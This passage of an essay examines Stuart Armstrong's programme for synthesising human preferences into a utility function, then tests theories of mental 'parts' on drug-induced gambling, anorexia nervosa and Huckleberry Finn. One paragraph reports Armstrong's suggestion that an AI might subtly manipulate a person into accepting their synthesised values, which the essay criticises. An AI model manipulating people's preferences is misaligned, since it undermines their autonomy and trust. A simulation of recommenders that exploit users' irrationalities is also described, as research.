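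Some of these assumptions are so familiar that programmers might add them without noticing. For instance, we assume that a man who is red in the face and shouting insults is angry, and that this is bad. Other assumptions settle conflicts within a person, for example by ranking moral values above tastes, or determine how preferences extend to new situations. Gorman and Armstrong think a complete list would be far too complicated to write by hand. They expect programmers to try some assumptions, see what the system does and revise them.

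Armstrong builds everything else on the assumption that people's preferences are the comparisons they make in their own mental models. When the woman who eats late at night pictures the cake and thinks how lovely it would be, that thought is a preference, and so is her thought the next morning that eating it was a mistake. Armstrong concedes that nothing in the universe compels us to define preferences this way.

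Armstrong's best reason for the definition is that it explains why more familiar evidence goes wrong. What people say can mislead us when they have a motive to lie, and so can what they do when they act irrationally, because in both cases the evidence doesn't match the model in their heads. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), he argues that a system with a theory of why such evidence misleads will cope with new failures better than a system with a list of old ones.

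Mental models are part of how the brain works, so the proof about behaviour does not rule out this approach. But we still have to find out what a pattern of brain activity represents. Armstrong's test is whether the pattern predicts the right thing. If we think it represents hunger but it appears only when someone is having sex, our interpretation is wrong.

That should work for cake and rabbits, but it is less clear that it works for "better". If we swapped "better" and "worse" throughout our reading of the woman's models, they would predict the presence of cake and fruit equally well. As with Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed pair, only another normative assumption can rule out the swapped reading.

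### Comparisons that leave out most of the world

Armstrong calls each of these comparisons a *partial preference*. It compares two situations along one dimension and holds everything else fixed. For example, someone wondering whether to invite a friend to the cinema pictures the film, themselves and the friend, and almost nothing else affects the comparison.

*Partial preferences and models* makes this precise by dividing the facts about a world into a foreground, y, and a background, z. A person with a partial preference for y⁺ over y⁻ judges that

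(y⁺, z) is better than (y⁻, z) for every z in the normal range.

For someone deciding whether to run or walk home, y might include how tired they are and whether a friend is waiting. Sweden's GDP and the position of the Voyager 2 probe belong to z. These variables are irrelevant only within their normal range, since Voyager 2's position would matter if the probe were about to land on the person.

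This definition compares two fixed values, so it cannot express a simple thought like "the more people smile, the better", as *Toy model piece #1* points out. Armstrong replaced it with a *preorder*, a ranking that allows ties and can leave some pairs unranked, and admitted that this was further from how people think. *Toy model piece #4* later listed two failed attempts at a definition. A rough idea of partial preferences may be enough for finding examples, but a programme that builds everything out of them will eventually need an exact definition.

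Each partial preference also has a *weight*, which represents how strongly the person holds it. *One-step hypothetical preferences* writes the judgement as a function J of two situations. If the woman prefers cake to fruit, J(cake, fruit) is positive and equal to the weight, and J(fruit, cake) is the negative of that number. Armstrong concedes that the weight is difficult to define, and everything that follows depends on it.

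### Asking without changing the answer

People make very few comparisons at any one moment, so Armstrong also includes the comparisons they *would* make if prompted. A *one-step hypothetical* is a brief prompt, such as a question from a friend or an item on television, that makes someone imagine a situation and judge it. The situation can be strange; one of his questions is whether a newly discovered tribe of Neanderthals should have human rights. The prompt must be the first in some period, perhaps a week, so that earlier prompts have not changed the person. Since nobody could ask all these questions, an AI would have to estimate the answers.

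Armstrong (2019), in *A small example of one-step hypotheticals*, imagines asking someone on many occasions what they would pay for a small violin. The answers average about 5.5, but they differ between morning, midday and evening, and they change if the question truthfully calls the violin handmade. We could take the plain average, give the evening answers more weight because there are fewer of them, or try to decide which time of day represents the person best. This is the same problem as Bernheim and Rangel's puzzle about choices made at noon and at eleven at night, and the prices alone do not solve it. Armstrong thinks the person's preferences about their own preferences should bear on the choice.

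Some questions set off a chain of reasoning. Armstrong considers whether ten firefighters should try to save a relic, supposedly from the True Cross, from the fire at Notre-Dame, given a 10% chance that all ten would die. He thinks about the relic's history, the millions who would enjoy seeing it, the fact that firefighters accept risks and the years of life they might lose, and decides against the rescue. He counts this answer as a collection of partial preferences, held together by a preference about how to reason. Someone who just thought that no object is worth a life would express a single partial preference.

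A person can also be wrong about what they will want. *Preference conditional on circumstances and past preference* describes someone who wants apples today, will want oranges tomorrow and falsely believes that they will still want apples. It gives this as a strong practical reason to assess preferences over time. For the woman in the kitchen, that would mean asking her at noon and again at eleven.

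### From narrow comparisons to general wants

The next step is to group similar comparisons. If the woman answers two differently worded questions about cake and fruit, a program can treat them as the same question and average the weights. The program then extends each group to situations she has not imagined. For instance, a fear of being mugged might become a dislike of violence and theft in any possible world. Armstrong expects standard machine learning to do much of this grouping and extending.

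*Full toy model for preference learning* shows that the extension can be made in several ways. An imaginary robot sorts red cubes and blue eggs into bins, and then purple cubes and purple eggs start to arrive. The robot could ignore them, treat a purple cube as a less valuable red cube, or put purple cubes and purple eggs into two separate extra bins. All three policies give the same result for every object the robot has sorted so far. The choice between them depends on how the learning program generalises, on the designer's defaults or on the robot's own preferences about which policy to use.

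With people, the new cases can be much harder. Armstrong imagines a race of slaves, bred to want strongly to serve, who do not enjoy serving. Our intuitions about this case conflict because our objections to slavery come from a world in which masters coerce their slaves and people usually enjoy roughly what they want. Armstrong would give less weight to preferences about such extreme situations, and would prefer that the world avoid them.

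The program then puts the preferences on a common scale, multiplies each by its weight and adds them up. Armstrong expects the sum to produce compromises, because few preferences are exact opposites. For example, an altruist with murderous urges might combine charity work with aggressive online games.

Armstrong treats *identity preferences* differently. These concern the kind of person someone wants to be. For example, a person may want to understand black holes themselves, not just want somebody to understand them. He thinks these preferences are fragile, so he combines them using a smoothed minimum, which depends mainly on the least satisfied preference. Suppose one job would satisfy a person's wish to be honest to degree 9 and their wish to be kind to degree 1, while another would satisfy both to degree 4. Adding the scores favours the first job by 10 to 8, but taking the minimum favours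 the second by 4 to 1.

The finished utility function would leave out preferences that rest on factual errors. If a man wants to date someone only because he wrongly thinks it would make him happy and respected, the system would keep his wishes for happiness and respect but steer him away from the date. It would not correct his morals, and Armstrong accepts that an evil person would get an evil utility function.

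### Wants about wants

A *meta-preference* is a preference about which preferences to have or how to weigh them, such as "I want to be more generous". In Armstrong's construction, it raises or lowers the weights of the preferences below it. He gives the Future of Life Institute an example much like the woman's. By default, he says, a wish to be thin does not take priority over a wish for a delicious piece of cake. But people often have meta-preferences that favour their long-term goals, and these give the wish to be thin more weight.

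Suppose the woman's craving for cake has a weight of 5 and her health goal a weight of 3, and she can either have cake or go without. She has the cake, because the craving has the larger weight.

| Her meta-preference | Craving | Health goal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 3 | Cake |
| Cuts the craving by a fifth | 4 | 3 | Cake |
| Halves the craving | 2.5 | 3 | No cake |

A higher-order preference does not automatically override those below it. In *Full toy model for preference learning*, a meta-preference changes the weight of each preference below it by no more than its own weight, and no weight can fall below zero. Under this rule, the woman's wish to be rid of the craving needs a weight of more than 2 to reverse the result. The construction avoids the regress that troubled Frankfurt because it does not need a highest desire with final authority. It also seems right about half-hearted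 ideals. As Armstrong says, a vague wish to meet some formal standard need not overrule a strong love for a particular person.

Meta-preferences can also correct odd results from the earlier steps. The first calculation for the sorting robot gives some eggs on a conveyor belt a positive value, which makes no sense, because the robot has never compared eggs on the belt with eggs anywhere else. The robot also has a fairly weak meta-preference that only the bins should matter. Its preferences about the belt are even weaker, so the meta-preference eliminates them, which removes the positive values.

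People may have preferences about the synthesis itself. The sorting robot, for example, wants the method to subtract the standard deviation from each weight, so that preferences count for less if their strength varies from one question to the next. Suppose the woman's craving has an average weight of 5 with a standard deviation of 2.5, because it depends on the hour, while her health goal is steady at 3 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The adjusted weights are 2.5 for the craving and 2.8 for the health goal, so she goes without cake.

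But a preference about the method is weighed against the default method rather than replacing it, and the designer decides how much weight the default has. The default favours cake by 2, while the adjusted method favours abstaining by only 0.3. If we mix the two results in proportion to their weights, the woman's preference about the method would need nearly seven times the default's weight to change the outcome.

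### A robot that turns on the radio

Armstrong applied the same ideas directly to a system with parts. He and the AI researcher Dylan Hadfield-Menell had discussed how to work out the goals of a corporation whose employees do not always act in its interests, and Armstrong turned the question into an example about a robot.

The robot has to move an object, A, into storage. Its top level forms a plan to grip A. A lower level detects that another object, B, is in the way and passes down the task of gripping B. The part that receives this task turns on the radio and then grips B. The robot moves B aside, returns to A and puts it in storage. Apart from turning on the radio, this is a sensible way to store A.

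Armstrong compares two programs that might control the part that grips B.

| | Algorithm 1 | Algorithm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | B not gripped | B not gripped, no enjoyment |
| Goal | B gripped | B gripped and enjoyment |
| Expected effect of turning on the radio | B gripped | Enjoyment |
| Expected effect of the gripping action | B gripped | B gripped |
| Procedure | Until the goal is met, run plans that seem to bring it closer | The same |

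In Algorithm 1, the music is a mistake. The program turns on the radio, perhaps because the vibrations once shook B loose, then detects that this has not worked and grips B in the usual way. In Algorithm 2, the music is deliberate and has the effect the program predicts. The part of the robot that plays it has a goal that the other parts lack, and Armstrong calls this part a subagent.

We could use the stability criterion to distinguish the two programs without reading the code. If somebody started this part of the robot when B was already gripped, Algorithm 1 would have nothing left to do, while Algorithm 2 would still turn on the radio. Armstrong reads the code instead, and acknowledges that naming a variable "Enjoyment" does not show that anything is being enjoyed.

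Armstrong thinks that with Algorithm 1, the whole robot clearly has the goal of storing A but is not fully rational about it. With Algorithm 2, its goal could be storing A, turning on the radio, or some mixture of the two. The same structure could describe an employee following a manager's instructions, or a part of a brain that the rest of the brain does not endorse. He concludes that the system's true goal is underspecified. Looking from outside, he would judge by how closely the part resembles an independent being and how closely its "Enjoyment" resembles real enjoyment.

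The answer becomes more definite if the robot contains a component that assesses the others. If this component keeps recommending changes that would make the robot better at storing A, such as deleting the Enjoyment goal, Armstrong would count that as a strong meta-preference for storage alone. In other systems, some components protect other parts of the system. For example, a corporation's legal and personnel departments may defend tolerable working conditions even when these don't benefit shareholders. If a system has no meta-preferences, Armstrong thinks there are several ways to assign goals to the whole system, many of them equally valid.

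Whether a step is a mistake can depend on other parts of the system. In a later version of the example, Armstrong notes that turning on the radio is wasteful if a higher level of the robot counts the steps it takes. If a higher level wants music, the same step is useful, even though the part that grips B never received that preference.

The woman has something like a self-assessing component, because she thinks about her eating and tries to change it. If she leaves cake off the shopping list and asks her husband to lock the larder, she shows a meta-preference against the craving. If she notices the craving and does not mind it, that is a reason to leave its weight alone. The self-assessing component might still be the same as the dieter. That matters less here than it did for reflective endorsement, because the assessment only shifts weights and does not have to represent the whole person.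 The method still requires someone to measure how large those shifts should be.

### Pieces smaller than subagents

Armstrong's programme identifies a person's preferences from their mental mechanisms and adjusts them according to what the person endorses. Two people who behaved identically in every situation could therefore have different preferences if their mental models differed. Armstrong notes that this conflicts with some versions of functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by the role it plays and not by what it is made of.

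The units in Armstrong's synthesis are much smaller than subagents. One example is the comparison "This cake would taste better than that apple", which involves no planning and may be gone when the woman closes the fridge. We could sort hundreds of such comparisons into a dieter and a craver, or into an abstainer and a snacker, but the synthesis uses the comparisons directly. Her husband could therefore get advice about the larder without first settling which subagents she has. The utility function would not explain how her behaviour arises, since it scores outcomes and does not predict what she will eat.

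The problem of how to divide a person recurs when the programme groups comparisons. Suppose the woman's wish to be thinner has a weight of 3, and so does her wish to fit into last summer's dress. If these are separate wants, their weights add up to 6 and outweigh a craving of 5. If they are two phrasings of one want, the programme averages them to 3, and the craving outweighs it. Armstrong would let learned similarities and the woman's meta-preferences guide the grouping. But her answers may not settle it, and then the advice depends on how finely someone has divided her wants.

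### Objections and replies

Extending a preference can require knowledge that nobody has. One reader of the agenda valued positive conscious experiences but could not tell whether an arbitrary physical system contained a mind that was having one. The reader could not see how standard machine learning would extend this preference to all possible worlds, and suggested that we first need to understand what people are doing when they solve such problems by philosophy. Armstrong agreed that machine learning was inadequate, but thought the problem arose earlier, in working out what the ideas in someone's head refer to. The problem is no easier there, because his test works for rabbits only if we can check whether a rabbit is present, and we have no comparable check for consciousness in an unfamiliar machine.

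Meta-preferences can also refer to themselves. "I want a simple moral system" is a simple preference, so it could keep increasing its own weight, while "I want complex values" is also simple and could undermine itself. Armstrong deals with most such cases by ordering meta-preferences and letting each affect only those below it. But he told the Future of Life Institute that he expects people to reject almost any synthesis an AI hands them, because somebody else worked it out, and that he cannot capture this within the system.

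Armstrong has suggested involving the person in building the utility function and perhaps, once we are confident that it is safe, letting the AI subtly manipulate the person into accepting it. A reader replied that people who discovered the manipulation would rebel even more. That seems right, and the suggestion is hard to reconcile with Armstrong's efforts elsewhere to stop an AI from influencing the preferences it is learning.

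Even with meta-preferences, the designer's choices are hard to keep out. Armstrong looked for an ideal way to put preferences on a common scale but did not find one. The method he used in 2019 scores the best outcome 1 and the average outcome 0. If the woman can only have cake or nothing, cake scores 1 and having nothing scores −1 on her craving, and the scores are reversed on her health goal. With weights of 5 for the craving and 3 for the health goal, cake totals 2 and having nothing totals −2.

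Adding fruit as a third option can reverse the ranking of cake and nothing, even though the weights stay at 5 and 3. If the craving cares only about getting cake and the health goal only about avoiding it, the craving gives cake 1 and the other options −0.5, while the health goal gives cake −2 and the others 1. Cake now gets 5 − 6 = −1, and going without gets −2.5 + 3 = 0.5. Armstrong would average over a vastly larger set of outcomes, so adding one option would hardly matter, but the result would still depend on which set was chosen.

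Armstrong replies that he wants an adequate result, not an ideal one. A small change in the method may greatly change what an AI does, but it should not change whether the outcome is acceptable. He compares his defaults to an initial design for a racing car, with four wheels, a cockpit and a motor, which is then handed to an AI that will change most of it. This defence is fair if the aim is to avoid disasters, but it is less useful to the woman's husband. He wanted to know whether to help her have cake or go without, and neither would be a disaster.

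A related criticism is that a learning system should perhaps find its own way of representing preferences, because large AI models with plenty of computing power have often beaten systems built on human ideas about how to solve the problem. Armstrong answers that we can check whether a program has won a game or classified an image correctly, but we have no correct utility function to compare with the one a system learns. More data therefore cannot tell us, for example, that we have simplified someone's values too much.

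Armstrong also ties the result to the person as they are now. He describes a version of himself who wants to be more compassionate and keeps producing successors who want the same. Eventually one of them values rocks as much as people and gets rid of the people to protect the rocks. The interviewer asked whether preferring the present self was just another bias. Armstrong replied that we have to start from some set of preferences, and that enough pressure could turn him into a saint or a Nazi, so we can select among his future selves only by standards that he holds at least partly now. This is a practical answer to Carlsmith's worry about the many possible endings of reflection, although it gives considerable authority to whatever the person currently wants.

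Much therefore depends on how people answer short questions, and their answers may be glib. Someone who has never thought about Neanderthals could give any answer and later defend it to stay consistent. Another reader made the same point about tea and coffee. A person may have no mental model of the choice until asked, and the model they then invent will depend on the question's wording. Armstrong accepts that the questions partly reveal preferences and partly create them. He expects the answers to contradict one another, but not at random, so the pattern should be informative.

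That is plausible for violins, where the time of day and the word "handmade" have regular effects, but we still have to decide which answers to trust. Armstrong regards later answers as tainted because the questioning has changed the person, whereas a commenter on the violin example pointed out that we usually think opinions improve with thought. If the woman were asked about cake, Armstrong would rely on her first reaction, while the commenter would rely on what she thinks after considering the question for a week.

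### From preferences to concepts

In 2019 Armstrong estimated that the agenda had about a 10% chance of leading to a safe AI, and a 95% chance that some of its ideas would be very useful to other approaches. His later work addressed specific parts of it.

Gorman and Armstrong simulated what happens when a system learns people's irrationalities as well as their preferences. Each day, a recommender picks one of 1,000 videos and tries to get a user to watch it to the end. Five features of each video appeal to the user's preferences, and five others, such as cliffhangers, exploit irrationalities. The chance that the user finishes a video is e^(−a² − b²), where a is the distance between the first five features and the user's preferences, and b is the distance between the other five and the user's irrationalities. Only a affects how much good the video does.

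A recommender with full information about the users got them to finish about 77% of its videos but left them worse off than if they had done something else, with an average score of about −2.4. One that always picked the video they would most prefer got them to finish only 46% but left them better off, with an average score of about +3. Among recommenders that started with partial information, the one that had only the users' preferences did the least harm. These results follow largely from how Gorman and Armstrong set up the model, but they illustrate why the two would rather teach a system values directly than have it learn people's biases and deduce their values from behaviour.

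By 2022 Armstrong was working at the company Aligned AI on *concept extrapolation*, which means extending a concept sensibly to situations unlike those in which it was learned. This work develops the step at which the sorting robot had trouble with purple cubes. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an interview with Daniel Filan, he describes an AI that learns from pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" written on them and unsmiling people with the word "sad". The AI then meets unsmiling faces marked "happy". It should notice that the expressions and words no longer go together as they did before, and produce both as candidates for what it was supposed to learn. Armstrong thinks that generating the right candidate is harder than choosing it afterwards, and he regards asking a human to choose as a stopgap for present systems.

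For the woman, this would mean looking for cases that separate the things she might want, such as the cake with calorie-free sweetener. If we still could not tell which she wanted, Armstrong would often try to satisfy several candidates at once, assuming that each gains less and less from additional resources. He admits that this works badly when the candidates are direct opposites.

Filan objected that a man who has always wanted more money in his bank account might, for all his past behaviour shows, want less once the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length. Armstrong answered that nothing else we know about human preferences suggests that they reverse for no reason, and that people would say they did not want theirs to. He was also willing to write a rule against such reversals into the system by hand and test whether it helped. He said on AXRP that engineers already put values into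 their programs this way, for instance when they treat every list-style article as probable clickbait, and that they may not realise it.

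## Three cases on which the criteria disagree

It would hardly matter which criterion we used if they all picked out the same parts in real people. The woman in the kitchen is a poor test of whether they do, because her conflict is mild and imaginary. Drug-induced gambling, anorexia nervosa and Huckleberry Finn's decision to help a runaway slave are harder tests. In each case, people can disagree about which parts exist and, separately, about which part should count. A doctor and a patient might agree that the patient has a powerful urge to gamble but disagree about whether to respect it.

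### Gambling brought on by a drug

Parkinson's disease gradually reduces dopamine in the brain. Patients take levodopa, which the body converts into dopamine, or *dopamine agonists*, which act on the dopamine receptors directly. *Pathological gambling caused by drugs used to treat Parkinson disease* (Dodd, Klos and colleagues, 2005) describes 11 patients who had recently become pathological gamblers. All were taking an agonist at ordinary doses, and seven had begun gambling within three months of starting it or raising the dose.

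Psychiatric News' *Do Dopamine Agonists Spark Gambling Compulsion?* describes two of these patients under the names Derrick and George. Derrick, who had never gambled before, lost $5,000 on the internet within a few months. George used to visit casinos about four times a year and keep to a limit, but on the drug he wanted to gamble two or three times a week. He called the urge an "incredible compulsion", and it persisted even when he could see he should stop.

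Estimates of how common this is vary a good deal. Weintraub and colleagues (2010) surveyed 3,090 patients in the United States and Canada and found that 5% had a gambling disorder and 13.6% had some *impulse control disorder*, counting compulsive buying, eating and sexual behaviour as well. *Prevalence and clinical characteristics of impulse control disorder* (Carvalho Neto, Soares and colleagues, 2026) lists gambling rates from other countries, including 5.4% in Italy, 1.3% in South Korea and 10.7% in a small Spanish study. *Clinical aspects of impulsive-compulsive behaviors under dopaminergic treatment* (Wolfschlag, Ståhl and colleagues, 2026), a review of 349 studies, gives a median of 3.9%. For comparison, *The role of dopamine in risk taking* puts the lifetime rate among the general public at 0.9% to 2.5%.

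Surveys taken at one moment miss people who develop a disorder later. According to the American Academy of Neurology's *Half of Those on Parkinson’s Drugs May Develop Impulse Control Problems* (2018), researchers in France followed 411 patients for an average of about three years. They estimated that 52% of those who had ever taken an agonist would develop an impulse control disorder within five years, compared with 12% of those who never had.

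The urge usually goes away when patients stop taking the drug. Dodd's group followed up eight of their 11 patients, and all eight lost the urge after tapering or stopping the agonist. George stopped abruptly, and two days later the change was "like a light switch being turned off". Recovery is often slower. Of 30 patients in the French study who stopped taking agonists, half still had a disorder a year later. Stopping can also cause a withdrawal syndrome of depression, anxiety and cravings for the drug. *Dependence, withdrawal and rebound of CNS drugs* traces this syndrome to a report from 2010.

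### Did the drug add a gambler?

Starting and stopping a drug is close to the kind of intervention that the stability criterion requires, but nobody chose at random who would stop, and withdrawal also changes a person's mood. The results are good evidence that something in these patients wanted to gamble while they took the drug, but weaker evidence for a part that wants *only* to gamble. Six of Dodd's patients, including George, also felt driven to eat, drink, shop or have sex to excess, and these urges faded together when they reduced or stopped the drug.

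What is known about the mechanism supports the same conclusion. Suck Won Kim, a psychiatrist who treats gamblers, suggested to Psychiatric News that agonists overexcite dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens. Berridge's work on wanting and liking also implicates this region in the pull towards many kinds of reward. A patient's surroundings may then determine which reward becomes the problem. Carvalho Neto and colleagues examined 90 patients in southern Brazil and found that 21 had symptoms of binge eating and only one had symptoms of gambling. The gambler was not taking an agonist. They attributed the low rate of gambling to limited access to legal gambling. But some patients gamble and do nothing else to excess, which is hard to explain if the drug strengthens all wanting equally.

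It is also unclear whether the drug creates a want or strengthens an old one. Suppose George kept a diary for a year before taking the drug and a year on it, and recorded gambling on 4 days in the first year and 130 in the second. Describing both years with a single rate takes about 507 bits, while using two rates and the date of the change takes about 393, so the shortest-description criterion clearly favors two regimes. The drug could have created a new part that gambles. But George could also have always had one part that would gamble on four days in five and a cautious part that would gamble on about one day in 175. If the drug raised the gambling part's weight from 10% to 70%, logarithmic pooling gives almost exactly the same two rates.

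Patients' histories also don't settle whether the want is new or an old one made stronger. Derrick seems to have gained a new want, while George's existing want seems to have grown stronger. *Recognition, management, and patient perspectives of impulsive-compulsive disorders in Parkinson's disease* (Wolfschlag, Cedergren Weber and colleagues, 2025) reports a Swedish survey in which 43 patients retrospectively rated their compulsive behaviours as already present before treatment, to a mild degree on average. A man in *Psychosis and concurrent impulse control disorder in Parkinson's disease* had played cards with friends twice a week since he was 20 and lost little. In his fifties, while taking pramipexole, the agonist that most of Dodd's patients took, he switched to slot machines and played alone through the night. If he had played cards for the company, his want to play slot machines was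 not a stronger form of the same want.

People with Parkinson's disease are typically cautious, but those who become gamblers tend to have the same risk factors as other gamblers, such as impulsiveness and a family history of addiction. Voon et al. (2017) therefore attribute these disorders to an interaction between the drug and the individual's vulnerability. That makes it less likely that the drug works alone, but a person can be prone to develop a want without already having it.

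The evolutionary criterion does not yield a gambling subagent, because playing slot machines did not help anyone's ancestors have more children. Under this criterion, the urge to gamble would presumably count as a malfunction of a system that evolved to seek food, mates and other rewards. This is conjecture, as are the criterion's applications to the anorexia and Huckleberry Finn cases.

### Whose urge is it?

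Many patients disown the urge. In *The Degradation Drug*, Elliott interviewed Jackie Christensen, who felt that "something was taking over my body" when she gambled. Others had no such feeling at the time. Marc Mancini, a former professor who sold a $1.2 million house to cover his gambling debts, occasionally wondered what he was doing, then thought, "It's fun! How can it be bad?" Vicki Dillon, a nurse, said that while taking another agonist she couldn't resist but also didn't care. After she stopped, she could barely watch a documentary about herself, and said, "It's not me."

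The reflective-endorsement criterion therefore gives different answers depending on when we ask the person. Watson's advice to consult people in a cool moment suggests asking them once they are off the drug, and most of us would agree. But the drug may have changed the judgement that endorses or disowns a want, so we are choosing between the person's judgement on the drug and their judgement off it. The usual reasons for choosing the later judgement are that the earlier one depended on a drug taken for other purposes, and that gambling ruined much else the person cared about. These are good reasons, but neither comes from the person's endorsement.

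Patients often accept other effects of the same drugs. Christensen wrote two books while taking pramipexole and felt that the writing was part of her. Hannah, who took it for depression, not Parkinson's, painted for more than 18 hours a day, insulted her friends and cut up a friend's paintings. She told Elliott that "the darkness came from the pill but the light was always mine". But when she came off the drug, she lost both her rage and her wish to paint. Her endorsement is a reason to treat the painting and the rage differently, but stability is not. The experiments on the true self suggest caution about her endorsement, since people tend to assign conduct they admire to the true self.

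Armstrong's method would give the urge some weight, because a gambler who pictures the casino and thinks how good it would be is making a real comparison. George's belief that it was time to quit would lower that weight, but Mancini had little that would lower it. Removing false beliefs, such as an expectation of winning, might lower it, but not if he gambled for fun. The method, applied strictly to Mancini as he then was, might well have favoured another night at the casino.

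Almost everyone agrees on how to treat these patients, even though it is unclear which parts they have. Doctors can reduce the agonist without knowing whether this removes a part that gambles or only makes it less active.

### When an illness becomes part of someone

People with anorexia nervosa restrict their eating to a dangerous degree, and many refuse treatment. In *Anorexia nervosa and personal identity*, Tan, Hope and Stewart (2003) gathered accounts from patients and their parents and found that some patients saw the illness as part of who they were. These patients may fear that successful treatment would remove part of themselves. Some patients also come to value thinness above life, according to *Deep Brain Stimulation in Anorexia Nervosa*, while others want to recover but find they cannot choose recovery or act on that choice.

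Hope, Tan and two colleagues returned to the subject in a study published by The Hastings Center (2011). Therapy Toronto's *Anorexia nervosa study finds presence of inner conflicts over the ‘real’ self* reports that they interviewed 29 women in treatment across the south of England. The interviewers had not planned to ask about authenticity, but the women often raised it. One described the anorexia and a real, logical self as two people inside her who fought constantly. She also said that the anorexia almost became part of her, so getting rid of it was bound to hurt.

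Later interviews suggest that a patient's view can change as the illness does. In *Externalizing your eating disorder*, many patients remembered a time when anorexia had completely absorbed them, and said they had since begun to see it as something separate. Severe illness sometimes left patients no room for their old selves. The study describes a spiral that may help explain this. Restricting food partly relieves anxiety and low mood, while eating and gaining weight make them worse, so a patient who eats may restrict again to feel better.

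If mood, weight and eating affect one another as strongly in this spiral as this suggests, it is hard to identify an anorexic part using the separate-mechanism criterion. To apply the stability criterion, we would restore the patient's weight and see whether she still wished to be thin. If the wish faded, starvation was helping to sustain it. But feeding her also changes her energy, mood and thinking, so it is a poor way to alter one part alone. A narrower test would be to offer her food that she was sure could not add weight. If she still refused it, she might want the relief of restricting more than she wants to be thin. These verdicts are conjecture, and so is the next.

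The shortest description of a severely ill patient probably contains only one part. If she refuses food on almost every occasion, a single ranking with thinness at the top describes nearly everything she does at meals. Adding a second part shortens the description only if she sometimes eats, as she might when she begins to recover. So the method could miss her conflict until she is getting better. Recording what she says as well as what she eats would help, since a woman who starves and says she is at war with herself is not behaving like a single agent.

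The evolutionary criterion identifies the part that the illness suppresses. Hunger is on Aunger and Curtis's list, but neither their list nor Griskevicius and Kenrick's includes a motive to starve. A defender of the criterion might describe the wish to be thin as a misfiring concern with status or with attracting a mate, which would give the patient two parts. But this explains little about a woman who says that controlling her food has nothing to do with status or mates.

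### Can a patient refuse food?

Doctors have to decide which part of a patient should count even without a theory of parts. They usually do this by assessing *mental capacity*, the ability to understand a decision, weigh the options and choose. Takimoto (2022), in *Key components of the mental capacity assessment of patients with anorexia nervosa*, gave physicians a description of a patient who refused treatment. In Japan, 23% of the physicians thought that patients with anorexia lack capacity, compared with 32% in the United Kingdom and 35% in the United States. Those who thought so placed more emphasis on the patient's "psychopathological values", roughly the values she holds because she is ill.

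Blanket judgements about capacity look wrong. *Eating disorders and palliative care specialists require definitional consensus and clinical guidance* cites a study of 70 women, ill for nearly nine years on average, in which clinicians judged that 46 had full capacity and 24 diminished capacity. Someone who thinks anorexia always removes capacity can reply that the standard tests measure reasoning and cannot detect a value that the illness has distorted. But *A lived experience response to the proposed diagnosis of terminal anorexia nervosa* cites critics who call some judgements of incapacity circular, because they infer incapacity from the anorexia itself. *The ability to value* adds that clinicians should not decide which values are correct, and that many patients hold conflicting values, such as wanting very much to be thin and not wanting to die.

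A patient who sees the illness as separate from herself makes her doctor's question easier to answer, but treatment may have taught her to see it that way. In family-based treatment, parents take charge of the patient's meals and therapists encourage the family to see the illness as separate from her. Young women in *I'm still here, but no one hears you* recalled losing control over their lives and losing their say in treatment. One compared herself to a caged monkey. If everyone around a patient attributes her objections to the anorexia, she cannot object as herself. Hope and colleagues left open whether women who separate the anorexic self from an authentic one recover better.

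*‘Terminal anorexia’* shows how much the timing can matter. In early 2022, at a much lower weight, its writer would probably have welcomed a diagnosis of terminal anorexia and permission to die. When they wrote the paper, they hoped for a life with a purpose, though they expected it always to include anorexia. They maintain that they had capacity in 2022, and that a person can both have capacity and be in conflict.

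On the endorsement criterion, the wish to be thin may therefore count for one patient but not another, or for the same patient one year but not the next. Armstrong's method would probably follow these changes, since a patient who prizes thinness would have meta-preferences that give the wish more weight. The method would remove wants that rest on mistakes about her body or the danger she is in, but would leave the preference of a patient who understands the danger and accepts it. People disagree much more deeply about what should count here than in the gamblers' case, because an illness that lasts for years can shape a person's judgement so thoroughly that no unaffected judgement is left to return to.

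### Huckleberry Finn's bad conscience

In Mark Twain's novel, Huck is a white boy travelling down the Mississippi with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck believes that helping Jim is stealing from Jim's owner, and at one point he sets out to turn him in. But when he meets men hunting for runaways, he tricks them into thinking there is smallpox on the raft. He feels he has done wrong. Later he writes to the owner to say where Jim is, then tears up the letter, accepting that he will go to hell for it.

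Nomy Arpaly sides with Huck against his conscience. As Harman (2007) sets out her central claim, people deserve praise when they respond to the features that actually make an action right, even if they don't believe it is right. Roughly, her argument is that helping Jim is right because Jim is a person with a claim to freedom, and that Huck has come to respond to him as a person while travelling with him, though he lacks the principles to say so. Huck therefore acts for the right reason, and his false theory of morality no more spoils the act than a false theory of grammar spoils a good sentence. In *Unprincipled virtue*, Arpaly (2003) also holds that acting against one's best judgement can be rational.

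In *Praise, blame and the whole self*, Arpaly and Schroeder (1999) use such cases to argue against the idea that a person's real self is the part that reflects or holds higher-order volitions. They propose that the better an act's motives are integrated into the whole personality, the more praise or blame the person deserves for it. A motive is well integrated if it is deep and does not conflict with other deep motives. Huck's sympathy can meet this standard even though he disowns it.

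The reviewer of *Unprincipled Virtue* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews also thinks that characters like Huck are virtuous and that virtue ethics has set its standard too high. Others doubt this. On an Aristotelian view, Huck is not to blame for lacking the belief that he should help Jim, but that blamelessness does not earn him praise. Some readers point to the end of the novel, where Huck goes along with Tom Sawyer's elaborate and cruel games while Jim is locked up. This is hard to explain if Huck had really grasped that Jim was a person like himself, and it suggests that good feelings need conscious thought to guide them. *Inverse enkrasia and the real self* accepts that people can be responsible for conduct that shows the quality of their will, but argues that defenders of this view should stop talking about real selves.

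That last reply matters most for a theory of parts. Huck's sympathy was good by Arpaly's standard because of what it responded to. It doesn't follow that his sympathy was more truly Huck than his conscience was. Nor does it follow that sympathy should count for more in judging what is good for *him*, since the strongest reason to want him to act on it is what happens to Jim.

Nobody can scan or experiment on Huck, so the other verdicts rest on the novel and a good deal of guesswork. If we record only what he does about Jim, the shortest description probably includes a wish to protect Jim but no conscience, with the last chapters as exceptions. If we also record Huck's thoughts, the description needs both. His sympathy leads him to adapt his means, from silence to an inventive lie, which counts in its favour under the stability criterion, but it seems to weaken when Tom is around. Sympathy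 and conscience presumably share most of their brain mechanisms. Both have plausible evolutionary origins, sympathy in making friends and conscience in keeping a good reputation among neighbours.

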